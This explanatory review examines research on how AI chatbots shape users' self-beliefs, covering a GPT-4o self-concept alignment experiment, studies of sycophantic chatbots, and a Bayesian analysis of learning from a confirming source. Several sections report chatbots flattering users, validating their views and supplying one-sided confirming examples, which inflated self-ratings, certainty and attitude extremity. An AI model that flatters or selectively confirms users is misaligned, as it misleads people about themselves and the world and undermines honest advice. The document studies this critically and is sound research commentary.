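# How AI Chatbots Change the Way Users See Themselves

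## Beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer messages in ordinary language, using large language models trained on enormous collections of text. People use them for code and homework, and also to talk over a quarrel, a rejection or a bad week at work. In those personal conversations, the replies are partly about the user. For example, a chatbot may tell users that they were brave, that they were not to blame, or that anyone would have felt the same.

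Most research on AI influence examines whether chatbots change opinions about politics, science or health. A smaller, newer, but quickly growing literature examines whether they change what people believe about themselves. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers on AI and the self from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Nearly 70 per cent of those papers date from 2024 or 2025.

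A *self-belief* is a belief about the person who holds it. A *world belief* is a belief about anything else, including other people. For example, "I am bad at exams" and "I am a neglectful sister" are self-beliefs, while "The exam was hard this year" and "My brother has stopped calling" are world beliefs.

Many beliefs are about both oneself and the world. "I was right in that quarrel" is partly about an event, including who promised what and who shouted first, and a third party with the text messages could settle some of that. It is also about a standard for what the two people owed each other, and about the speaker, whom it presents as fair-minded and wronged. A chatbot's reply that deals only with the event can still change how the speaker sees themselves.

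"It was my fault" is mixed in a different way. *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, a study of a rural community, separates attributions of cause (what led to the outcome) from attributions of blame (whether someone acted wrongly). A man who left the gate open caused the dog's escape, but whether he deserves blame depends on what he could have foreseen. Earlier work that the study cites suggests that the difference matters clinically, because seeing oneself as the cause can increase a person's sense of control over the future, while blaming oneself tends to bring guilt and shame.

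### The psychological terms

| Term | Meaning | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concept | The whole set of beliefs a person has about who they are | "I am a nurse, a father, shy with strangers and loyal to my friends." |
| Self-concept clarity | How definite, consistent and stable the self-concept is, whatever its content | "I know who I am, and that doesn't change from week to week." |
| Self-esteem | How favourably a person evaluates themselves overall | "I am satisfied with myself." |
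| Self-efficacy | A person's belief that they can do what a situation requires | "I can get through this interview." |
| Behavioural self-blame | Holding oneself responsible for a bad outcome because of what one did | "It happened because I didn't check the brakes." |
| Characterological self-blame | Holding oneself responsible for a bad outcome because of what one is | "It happened because I'm a careless person." |
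| Guilt | Distress at one's responsibility for a harm or wrong | "I feel terrible about lying to her." |
| Shame | Distress at falling short of the person one wants to be | "I can't bear being someone who lies." |
| Moral self-image | How good or bad a person currently takes themselves to be, morally | "I'm less honest than I'd like to be." |

Manchiraju (2026), in *Self-concept clarity*, treats clarity as a property of the form of self-knowledge, separate from its content. Two people can describe themselves in opposite terms and both have high clarity. Clarity also differs from self-esteem, since someone can have a clear but low opinion of themselves. Clear self-views can be wrong, so a conversation that leaves users feeling that they finally understand themselves may have raised clarity without improving accuracy. Self-efficacy, or people's belief in their own abilities, can also be mistaken.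 In one experiment covered in *AI-Mediated Self*, people who overestimated their own performance on reasoning tasks relied too little on AI advice, and their results suffered.

In 1979, the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman distinguished behavioural self-blame, which is blaming what one has done, from characterological self-blame, which is blaming the kind of person one is. She hypothesised that behavioural self-blame helps people adjust, because behaviour can change, while characterological self-blame leaves them helpless. The evidence is mixed. Glinder and Compas (1999), in *Self-Blame Attributions in Women With Newly Diagnosed Breast Cancer*, followed 76 patients and asked them about each kind separately. Behavioural self-blame correlated with more anxiety and depression at diagnosis (0.39) and three months later (0.49). Characterological self-blame predicted worse distress at six months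 and at a year, even after the researchers controlled for earlier symptoms. The two kinds correlated with each other at between 0.34 and 0.62. Blaming one's conduct looks less damaging in the long run than blaming one's character, but on these figures it isn't harmless, and many people do both.

Psychologists commonly draw the same line between guilt ("I did a bad thing") and shame ("I am a bad person"). Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, think this distinction fails because people can feel guilty for being cowardly or selfish, which is a judgement on the self, and can feel ashamed of one particular defect without condemning themselves as a whole. They distinguish guilt by its focus on responsibility for harm, and shame by its focus on the gap between the actual and the ideal self. They also describe how easily a person moves from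 "I did something bad" to "I am bad".

Moral self-image is narrower than self-esteem and less stable. In *The Moral Self-Image Scale*, Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel (2015) define it through nine traits, including honesty, fairness and kindness, and ask people how they currently compare with the person they want to be. The scale measures how moral people think they are, which can differ greatly from how moral they are. In the paper's example, a devout man who works with poor children has just argued with another driver. He may briefly think worse of himself than an investment banker who had a similar argument but has just given a little to charity.

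### Why other people's responses matter

In the classic account, *The Looking-Glass Self*, the sociologist Cooley (1902) argued that people feel pride or shame when they imagine how they appear to someone else and how that person judges what they see. He thought his own mirror metaphor hid the most important element, the imagined judgement, because a mirror does not judge. The feeling also depends on who is judging. A man feels cowardly in front of a brave person, and will boast to one acquaintance of a sharp business deal that he would hide from another.

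Psychologists call a person's belief about how others see them a *reflected appraisal*. This belief can be mistaken. In *Influence of peers' actual appraisals on moral self-representations of Chinese adolescents*, classmates' opinions affected adolescents' moral self-views indirectly, through what the adolescents thought their classmates believed about them. The adolescents often underestimated their classmates' opinions of them. Earlier research on Chinese adults found a different result, so the pattern may depend on age.

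People's views of themselves also seem to influence how they think others see them. In *Identity in interaction*, Gütges, Xi and colleagues (2026) prompted 99 adults, mostly students, eight times a day for ten days to rate statements such as "I am satisfied with myself" and "Others are satisfied with me". When a person's self-rating was one point above its usual level, their estimate of others' opinion was about half a point higher at the same moment. The link was strong even when people were alone. The design cannot show which rating influences the other, but in older experiments that Gütges and colleagues cite, people who judged how a partner saw them mostly reproduced their own view of themselves.

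A chatbot's appraisal appears on the screen, so the user has less to guess than with a classmate's. But Cooley's mechanism depends on the user seeing the chatbot as a judge, and users vary in how far they do. In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, a philosophical study, Osler (2025) observes that most people do not believe chatbots are conscious, yet many experience them as "quasi-others", with a personality and a history with the user. She adds that people also credit them with the impartiality of a machine. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) likewise argue that language models differ from earlier digital media because the exchange feels personal and reciprocal. However, in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that users who regard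 a chatbot as a mere tool may discount its social cues.

People also learn about themselves by watching what they do, without anyone else judging them. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea as self-perception theory. Someone who notices she has turned down three invitations in a row may conclude she is unsociable. Chatbots complicate this inference, since a user who sends a graceful apology may take it as evidence of his own tact even though a model wrote most of it.

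### Three reasons to study self-beliefs separately

A chatbot can draw on thousands of independent texts to answer a question about the boiling point of ethanol, but when a user asks "was I unkind to my brother?", it usually has only the account of the user, who was involved. Osler contrasts this with talking to her sister, who would readily agree that Osler is bossy but would be doubtful if Osler called herself quiet. A chatbot's memory of past conversations helps only a little, because those conversations were also the user's account.

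There is also often no outside fact against which to check a belief about oneself. No official record shows whether someone is patient, or was patient enough on a given day. Friends' ratings and records of behaviour provide some evidence, and a few self-beliefs, such as "I am good at chess", are easy to test. Osler doubts that a fully accurate life story is possible, but she still thinks something has gone wrong when a cruel person sees themselves as self-sacrificing. That seems right, because even a loose standard of accuracy can rule out some self-descriptions.

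Finally, a belief about oneself, unlike a belief about the weather, can become true because it changes how the person acts. A student who believes she is good at mathematics may work harder at it and become good at it. Manchiraju describes research on schooling in which academic self-concept and achievement each cause the other over time. The same can happen with negative beliefs. In work that Gütges and colleagues cite, young people's belief that others saw them as delinquent predicted delinquent self-views and later behaviour. But people don't always act in line with what they believe about themselves. Jordan and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had written a flattering story about themselves went on to behave less morally, while those who had written an unflattering one behaved better. On that evidence, a chatbot that convinces people they are good might lead them to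 behave slightly less morally.

### The case against a sharp division

Beliefs about oneself are still connected to beliefs about the world, and Cooley himself denied that they could be isolated. He compared the "I" to the nucleus of a living cell, which is more active and organised than the matter around it but formed from that matter and not sharply divided from it. He noticed that a golfer will say "I am in the long grass" when he means his ball. Osler separates factual knowledge about oneself, interpretation of those facts, and the stories people build from them, but calls all three "deeply interrelated".

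Beliefs about the world also strongly influence beliefs about oneself. A man who learns that most candidates fail a driving test the first time may stop thinking of himself as hopeless, though nobody has said anything about him. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI for help with communication, describes a similar case. A participant told a chatbot about a personal conflict, and its reply attributed a response in that conflict to concern rather than blame. This claim about motives also bears on whether the participant had anything to be blamed for.

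The three reasons for studying self-beliefs separately also apply to some beliefs about the world. A user's description of her absent husband is as one-sided as her description of herself, and a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that empties it. The difference is one of degree, but it is still useful because all three reasons tend to apply to self-beliefs at once, and a test of whether a chatbot gets its facts right would miss most of what can go wrong with such beliefs.

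### Four routes of influence

A chatbot can affect what users believe about themselves by praising or criticizing them directly, by making a moral judgment, by appearing to have certain traits itself, or by retelling their story.

Praise and criticism are the plainest ways that AI affects users' beliefs about themselves. Li and colleagues cite research in which positive AI feedback improved people's self-concept, and other research in which criticism from AI tools that assess faces, or negative AI feedback at work, made it worse. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of the role-play service Character.AI, compliments from bots validated identities that users were trying out. One bot, for example, told a user that their curves were beautiful. These users also put a lot of effort into directing the bots' characters, so they partly shaped the praise they received.

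A moral verdict, such as "you did nothing wrong" or "you owe her an apology", can change someone's moral self-image without changing their general self-esteem. Jordan and colleagues had students write about how they help other people, then gave them invented test results on how close they were to their own moral ideal. Among the 115 students in the analysis, those told they had met the ideal rose by 0.11 on a nine-point scale of moral self-image, and those told they were some way off fell by 0.18. Their self-esteem did not change. The shifts were small and came from a fake test rather than a chatbot, but a single piece of feedback produced them. Blame from others can also hurt someone who doesn't accept it. In *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, being blamed increased guilt when people's self-blame was low, but made no significant difference when self-blame was high.

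Users could take on a chatbot's traits without the chatbot saying anything about them. Li and colleagues review research that found that friends come to see themselves as more alike over time, and that strangers' self-descriptions converge after a short conversation. Their experiment tests whether people's self-ratings move toward a chatbot's personality in the same way, a process they call self-concept alignment.

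When a chatbot retells a user's experience, it can change what the events mean to the user even if it keeps the events the same. Osler imagines telling Claude about a hard day at work and being told that she was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation. The reply praises her, but it also presents an awkward afternoon as an act of courage, which she might not have seen it as on her own. She warns that users may defer to the chatbot's version because it seems objective, or may steer it, through what they disclose and how they prompt, until it confirms the story they wanted.

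How readily people accept a retelling depends on what they think the chatbot is. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) is about cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which a person looks for a more helpful reading of a negative thought. Participants who used AI for this saw it variously as a mirror, another self or a social actor, and their view shaped whether the new account felt authentic and their own. One dismissed the exercise because the AI "does not think". By contrast, a few interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* had begun to doubt themselves and question their identity, and one sometimes felt as if their partner was "dating the AI".

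## An experiment on personality: self-ratings move toward the chatbot's

To test for self-concept alignment, Li and colleagues had people chat with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. After one conversation, people's ratings of their own personality had moved slightly toward the model's ratings of itself. This shift is probably real, but it is much less certain that GPT-4o's personality caused it. GPT-4o describes itself in flattering terms, so people may have rated themselves more like it just because a pleasant talk made them feel better about themselves.

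### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 110 adults in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform, and 92 completed the study. Their average age was 39. Each person first rated how well 20 traits described them, on sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 per cent ("extremely"). Twelve of the traits were positive, such as cheerful, organised and loyal, and eight were negative, such as selfish, cranky and stingy. The researchers chose traits that earlier work had found likely to shift during a short interaction, so the results may overstate how easily self-beliefs change in general.

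A random half of the participants then chatted by text with GPT-4o about personal topics. They picked from a list of 15, which included their most treasured memory and what they would do if time and money were no object. The other 46 people chose from a list of impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet or what would make it hard to colonise Mars. Each chat had to last at least five minutes and ten turns, and the system ended it after fifteen minutes. The average was nine minutes and 21 turns. GPT-4o had instructions to discuss the user's topic in short, natural sentences and to ignore attempts to override its prompt. The instructions didn't specify a personality, so the model used its default one.

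Afterwards, participants rated themselves again on the same 20 traits. They also rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation and how well each trait described the chatbot.

To get a profile for GPT-4o, the researchers gave it the same scale 100 times, shuffled the traits each time, and averaged the answers. The answers were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between runs.

### Measuring the distance between a user and the chatbot

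Li and colleagues treated each set of ratings as a list of 20 numbers between 0 and 1, so a slider at 70 per cent counts as 0.70. The distance between a user and GPT-4o is the sum of the gaps on all 20 traits, whichever of the two has the higher rating:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |u_i - c_i|$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's rating on trait $i$ and $c_i$ is the chatbot's. A distance of 0 means identical profiles, and the largest possible distance is 20. The *degree of alignment* is the distance before the conversation minus the distance after it, so a positive number means the user ended up closer to the chatbot.

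The table below works through an example with only three traits. GPT-4o's ratings are its real averages, rounded, and the user is imaginary.

| Trait | GPT-4o | User before | Gap before | User after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Outgoing | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Stingy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Distance** | | | **0.65** | | **0.50** |

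The degree of alignment is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. This user moved away from GPT-4o on one trait but moved closer overall.

### How far the ratings moved

The average distance to GPT-4o fell from 4.188 to 3.832 among people who discussed personal topics, and from 4.545 to 4.384 among those who discussed impersonal topics. Across the 20 traits, those drops average 1.8 and 0.8 points per trait on the 100-point slider. If the topic made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.026). Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this comparison is the study's best evidence that the content of the conversation mattered.

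Li and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that alignment occurred with personal topics but not with impersonal ones. The drop in the impersonal group was nearly half as large as the drop in the personal group. It was not significant after a correction for making several comparisons at once (p = 0.279), but without the correction the p-value would be about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. So something common to both groups may also have moved the ratings, such as the chatbot's manner or the experience of filling in the same form twice. Ratings moved about one point per slider more in the personal group than in the impersonal group.

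People also moved the sliders a lot in other directions. On average, a person's second rating of a trait differed from the first by 7.8 points, up or down. The net movement toward GPT-4o was about a sixth of that.

Participants who talked longer tended to shift their self-ratings further toward the chatbot's (r = 0.245), but conversation length accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how far people shifted. Participants could stop at any time after the minimum, so the more engaged ones may have both talked longer and changed more.

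In the personal-topic group, 33 of 46 people (72 per cent) said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that most were unaware of the alignment. But few people could notice a shift of two points on a slider, so this is weak evidence about whether they would miss a larger one.

### Did the participants become more alike?

If everyone drifts toward the same chatbot, they should also drift toward each other. To test this, Li and colleagues measured the distance between every two people among the 46 in the personal-topic group (1,035 pairs). The average distance fell from 5.319 before the conversations to 5.065 after them, or 1.3 points per slider. The researchers report the drop as highly significant (p < 0.001).

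However, their test treats the 1,035 pairs as independent, even though each person belongs to 45 of them. If one participant with unusual answers gives more ordinary ones the second time, 45 distances shrink at once. Forty-six people form only 23 pairs in which nobody appears twice. The researchers obtained a test statistic of 10.0, but with 23 independent pairs, an effect of the same size would give about 1.5, which isn't significant. The correct figure lies between the two, and the researchers could find it by resampling whole people instead of pairs. They also ran this test only on the personal-topic group, so readers can't tell how much the other groups converged.

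Li and colleagues warn that if such shifts accumulate, millions of people using one model could come to see themselves in more similar ways. The worry is reasonable, but their data support it only weakly. There is much more evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which the arrival of ChatGPT coincided with a sharp drop in the variety of writing styles. The researchers also found it harder to infer people's traits from their writing once a language model had edited it. The edited text revealed less about the writer, but the writer's view of themselves need not have changed.

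### Alignment and enjoyment

Participants who moved further toward GPT-4o also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues propose that as people become more like the chatbot, they perceive its traits more accurately, which strengthens their sense of "shared reality" (agreement with statements such as "we saw the world in the same way") and so makes the conversation more enjoyable. Their statistical model is consistent with this chain, with an estimated effect of 0.259. But the same model contains a shorter path that skips accurate perception, from alignment to shared reality to enjoyment, and its estimated effect is 0.683, more than twice as large.

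The causal order is also uncertain, because participants gave all of these ratings after the conversation. Someone who enjoyed the conversation may rate the chatbot, the rapport and themselves more generously. A good mood would then move self-ratings toward GPT-4o's if its profile is favourable.

### Taking on a personality, or feeling better about oneself?

GPT-4o rated itself more favourably than the average participant did on 16 of the 20 traits, lower on all eight negative traits and higher on eight of the twelve positive ones. On those 16 traits, someone's self-ratings will move in the same direction whether they become more like GPT-4o or just feel better about themselves. The two explanations predict different results only for generous, organised, affectionate and loyal, where GPT-4o rated itself lower than the average participant did.

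The table gives average ratings out of 100 for those four traits, and for four of the others. The averages combine both topic groups.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Users before | Users after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 78.5 | 60.8 | 63.6 | Toward GPT-4o, more favourable |
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 | Toward GPT-4o, more favourable |
| Hot-tempered | 14.8 | 28.8 | 22.5 | Toward GPT-4o, more favourable |
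| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 | Toward GPT-4o, more favourable |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Away from GPT-4o, more favourable |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Away from GPT-4o, more favourable |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Toward GPT-4o, less favourable |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Toward GPT-4o, less favourable |

Of the four traits that could separate the explanations, two favored one and two favored the other, and none moved by more than two points. People mainly admitted to fewer faults. The largest changes were on negative traits, where ratings fell by an average of 3.8 points across all eight, while ratings on the twelve positive traits rose by an average of 1.1.

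Based on the published averages, the distance between the 92 users' average ratings and GPT-4o's ratings fell by 0.47, from 2.51 to 2.04, but the users' individual distances fell by only about 0.25 on average. If the chatbot were pulling users toward its own ratings, the individual distances should have fallen by more than the distance calculated from the average ratings. Suppose GPT-4o rates its own stinginess at 0.10, and two users start at 0.30 and 0.05. If both move toward 0.10, the first user's rating falls and the second's rises. Both individual distances shrink, but the two movements partly cancel out in the average rating.

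Suppose instead that both users just feel less stingy, and each lowers their self-rating by 0.05. Their average rating gets 0.05 closer to GPT-4o's. But the first user has moved closer and the second further away, so the average of their individual distances hasn't changed. The real figures look more like this second case, which suggests that many participants who already rated themselves more favourably than GPT-4o did moved further in that direction. Since the averages combine both groups, they can't rule out some pull toward GPT-4o among people who discussed personal topics.

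People who started further from GPT-4o did not move significantly more than people who started close to it. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that alignment happens widely, whatever a person's starting point. But the idea that the chatbot pulls people toward its own personality does not fit well with this result, because people who start further away have further to go and should move more. With only 92 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

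People may feel better about themselves after a personal conversation because the topics included accomplishments they were proud of, friendships and things they were grateful for. Writing about those in a diary might have the same effect. GPT-4o may also have praised them. The researchers searched all 1,919 turns of conversation for the traits on their scale and found explicit mentions in only 13, which they think rules out direct feedback as the sole cause. But a search for words like "generous" or "loyal" would miss a reply such as "what a thoughtful thing to do", so praise is still a possible explanation.

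### Does GPT-4o have the personality it reports?

The study also assumes that GPT-4o's answers to a questionnaire describe how it comes across in conversation, and there is some reason to doubt this. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), researchers gave a standard personality questionnaire to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models' answers leaned toward the socially desirable end of each trait. Those three models also identified the questionnaire as a personality survey with over 90 per cent accuracy from as few as five questions. *The Personality Trap* (2026) suggests that such scores may partly reflect a tendency to give desirable answers rather than stable traits.

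Li and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that participants' average ratings of the chatbot correlated at 0.954 with GPT-4o's ratings of itself. But a high correlation is almost inevitable with a list of twelve good traits and eight bad ones, because any two favourable descriptions will match fairly well. Even participants' average ratings of themselves, made before they used the chatbot, correlate with GPT-4o's self-ratings at about 0.92.

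One remedy is to have respondents choose between equally desirable traits. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a questionnaire for models that pairs statements this way, so that a model can't make a good impression just by picking the one that sounds nicer. The same format could help with human participants. If they had to choose whether "loyal" or "outgoing" described them better, a good mood alone wouldn't favour either answer.

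A more direct test would give the chatbot a different personality. If people who talked to a reserved, disorganised chatbot came to see themselves as more reserved and disorganised, a general boost in self-regard could not explain it. Li and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the chatbot's traits, which would also show whether a developer's choice of default personality matters. Swapping GPT-4o for another company's model probably wouldn't vary the traits enough. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, published in November 2026, reports on a comparison between the self-descriptions of 70 people and those of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The models' self-descriptions showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's.

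### Do people converge with each other in the same way?

The experiment follows the design of a study of human conversations. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), the psychologist Christopher Welker and colleagues put people in groups of four and had each person talk to the other three. Partners' self-views tended to become more similar after they talked, which the researchers called "inter-self alignment". The more a pair converged, the more they enjoyed their conversation and wanted to talk again, provided that both had changed their self-views. Li and colleagues looked for change only in the users, since they didn't measure GPT-4o's profile again after each conversation.

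The human study had no group of people who rated themselves twice without a conversation. *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations* (Izuma and Kakinuma, 2025) showed that self-ratings can converge even when people don't talk. Any rating contains some random error, and people tend to answer more consistently the second time they fill in a form. When the error shrinks, two people whose answers already resemble each other will look more alike, even if neither has changed their mind. Izuma and Kakinuma first showed this in a simulation, and then had participants rate themselves on 60 traits, do arithmetic for about ten minutes, and rate themselves again. Their self-ratings converged, and so did their ratings of how positive the trait words were, which have nothing to do with the self.

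Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, accepted the criticism and added the missing comparison group, in which 64 people rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no arranged conversation in between. Their ratings converged, but less than those of people who had talked. The difference was modest after one conversation (0.28 standard deviations) and larger across all the conversations (0.54). A student thesis that Izuma supervised at his university, *自己間整合における会話要因の検証* (森﨑, 2025; roughly, "Testing the role of conversation in inter-self alignment"), pooled three datasets and also found more convergence among people who had talked, even after allowing for how different each pair was at the start. Pairs that started further apart also converged more, a pattern that Li and colleagues did not find with GPT-4o.

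So human conversation does seem to bring self-views together, but part of the effect in the original study came from asking the same questions twice. The GPT-4o study has the same problem to some extent. Li and colleagues argue that the difference between their two groups rules out this explanation, since everyone filled in the scale twice. That is a good argument about the difference itself, unless thinking about one's own life for nine minutes makes one's answers steadier. But repeated questioning could still have contributed to the total movement in either group and to the finding that participants became more alike, because the study had no comparison group that never talked to a chatbot.

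### Replications and newer models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the GPT-4o experiment, either with the same model or a newer one. The result therefore comes from one sample of 92 Americans and one model that is no longer current. No experiment has directly compared a chatbot's influence with a human partner's, so it is unclear which is greater.

The closest related evidence concerns people's wording. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a 2026 analysis of conversations between people and AI, found that users' pronouns shift toward the model's style as a chat goes on, with users saying "I" less. The shift was small, and "I" also declines in ordinary telephone conversations between people. Overall, the model adapted to its users more than they adapted to it, but it did not move closer to them over the conversation. Users were not asked how they saw themselves, and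 people can pick up a chatbot's phrasing without changing their opinion of their own character.

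## Flattering and disagreeable chatbots: rating oneself better than average

Li and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had taken on some of GPT-4o's personality or had just come away with a better opinion of themselves. One way to test the second possibility is to give people either a flattering or a disagreeable chatbot and compare how they then rate themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about politics. Sycophantic chatbots, which agreed with participants and validated their views, led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

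### The three experiments

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment with 1,083 American participants. They rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short discussion with GPT-4o, and then gave the same ratings again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the chatbot. One had no special instructions, another was instructed to validate and affirm the participant's perspective, and a third was instructed to question it and suggest alternatives. The control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

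The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. This time the researchers dropped the version without instructions and used two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots. One version supplied facts about the topic, and the other only validated or only disagreed.

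Each experiment had more than ten times as many participants as Li and colleagues' study. The researchers also controlled how the chatbot behaved, so a difference between groups is good evidence that its behaviour was the cause. The paper came out as a preprint in September 2025, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) still cites that version.

### The better-than-average effect

Most people rate themselves above average on traits they value, which psychologists call the *better-than-average effect*. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked people to compare their driving with that of others, and 93 per cent of the American participants put themselves in the more skilful half. At most half of all drivers can belong there, but the figures don't show which participants overrated themselves.

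Someone may be right that she is more intelligent than most people, even if she came to think so after a chatbot agreed with her. But a short discussion of gun control can't have made her more intelligent, and random assignment makes the groups about equally intelligent on average. If one group then rates itself higher than another, something other than intelligence caused the difference.

Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that sycophantic chatbots inflated users' self-ratings, but they don't give the size of the effect there. The drop they report for disagreeable chatbots concerns political attitudes, not self-ratings. If a disagreeable chatbot did lower users' self-ratings, it could make them more accurate for the many people who overrate themselves, but it would make them less accurate for people who already underrate themselves.

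A better-than-average rating compares oneself with others, so it can rise because people think better of themselves or because they think worse of everyone else. The second is quite plausible in a political conversation, since a chatbot that assures a user she is right about abortion also implies that a large part of the country is wrong. Asking people to rate themselves and the average person separately would show which opinion had changed.

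### Attitudes changed for a different reason, perhaps

The experiments also measured political attitudes, which are beliefs about the world rather than about oneself. A person can become more certain about gun control without feeling any smarter, so the results for attitudes and self-ratings need separate explanations.

In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that talking to the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted an increase. The sycophantic chatbot had been instructed to flatter, so an ordinary chatbot may have a smaller effect.

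Rathje and colleagues ran a third experiment to find the cause. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. They conclude that a one-sided selection of facts made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

The paper does not explain why self-ratings rose. Its explanation for attitudes does not carry over, because a list of facts about immigration contains nothing about the user's empathy. The design of the third experiment could settle whether facts are needed. If self-ratings rise as much when the chatbot only validates people, facts are unnecessary. If they rise only when it supplies facts, people may be drawing conclusions about themselves from having been right.

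### From agreement about politics to a better opinion of oneself

The simplest explanation for the higher self-ratings is that the chatbots praised people directly. In a later experiment, Batista and Griffiths used a prompt, modelled on the one from Rathje and colleagues, that told the chatbot to make participants feel intelligent and correct. A chatbot given these instructions may well call a user's political opinion thoughtful or compassionate, which also compliments the user.

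Agreement from a chatbot could also raise users' opinions of themselves without any compliments, because people treat their political opinions as evidence of what they are like. Someone who supports universal healthcare may see this as a sign of compassion, and an opponent may see their own view as a sign of good sense. A chatbot that agrees with either of them also supports what they believe the opinion shows about them. In studies of personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right.

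Or people may just feel good after a pleasant conversation and rate everything about themselves more generously, as they may have done after talking to GPT-4o about their treasured memories. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, draw on self-affirmation theory, which holds that people are motivated to protect their sense of worth and therefore readily accept praise. They also think AI flattery differs from human flattery because it usually happens in private, with nobody else there to question it, so they expect it to act mainly on the user's self-concept.

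These explanations predict different patterns across traits. If people infer their traits from their opinions, a conversation about healthcare should raise their ratings of how compassionate and well informed they are, but have little effect on their ratings of punctuality or sense of humour. A good mood should raise all of these ratings. Direct praise should raise ratings of the traits the chatbot praised, which researchers could check in the transcripts.

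### A formal account of learning from a sycophantic source

Sycophancy can mislead people who are neither vain nor gullible. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it can mislead even a perfect reasoner who mistakes the chatbot's replies for independent evidence.

The reasoner follows Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis gains probability when it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. The reasoner starts with some evidence $d_0$, which gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. The reasoner then picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, at random according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and reply with an example of how the world really works. After many such examples, the reasoner would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth.

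A sycophantic chatbot instead replies with an example $d_1$ that is typical of a world in which $h^*$ is true. The reasoner doesn't know this and updates as usual:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) = \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\, p(h' \mid d_0)}$$

To see what the conversation has achieved, Batista and Griffiths average this new belief over every hypothesis the reasoner might have picked and every example the chatbot might have given:

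$$\int \sum_{h^*} p(h^* \mid d_0)\, p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\, \mathrm{d}d_1 = \int p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)\, \mathrm{d}d_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. On average, the reasoner's belief after talking to the chatbot is therefore the same as the one they started with.

Individuals still become more certain. Suppose 100 people see the same evidence, which makes hypothesis A 70 per cent likely and B 30 per cent likely. About 70 of them tell the chatbot they think A is true, get one example after another that fits A, and end up almost sure of it. The other 30 become almost sure of B in the same way. The group's average confidence in A is still about 70 per cent, but hardly anyone is still in doubt.

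Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. After each of the first two guesses, the chatbot (GPT-5.1) showed them another sequence. When it picked sequences that fitted their guess, 8.4 per cent found the rule, and their confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100. When it gave random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The results for GPT-5.1 without special instructions were much like those for the confirming version, with 5.9 per cent finding the rule and confidence rising by 5.4 points.

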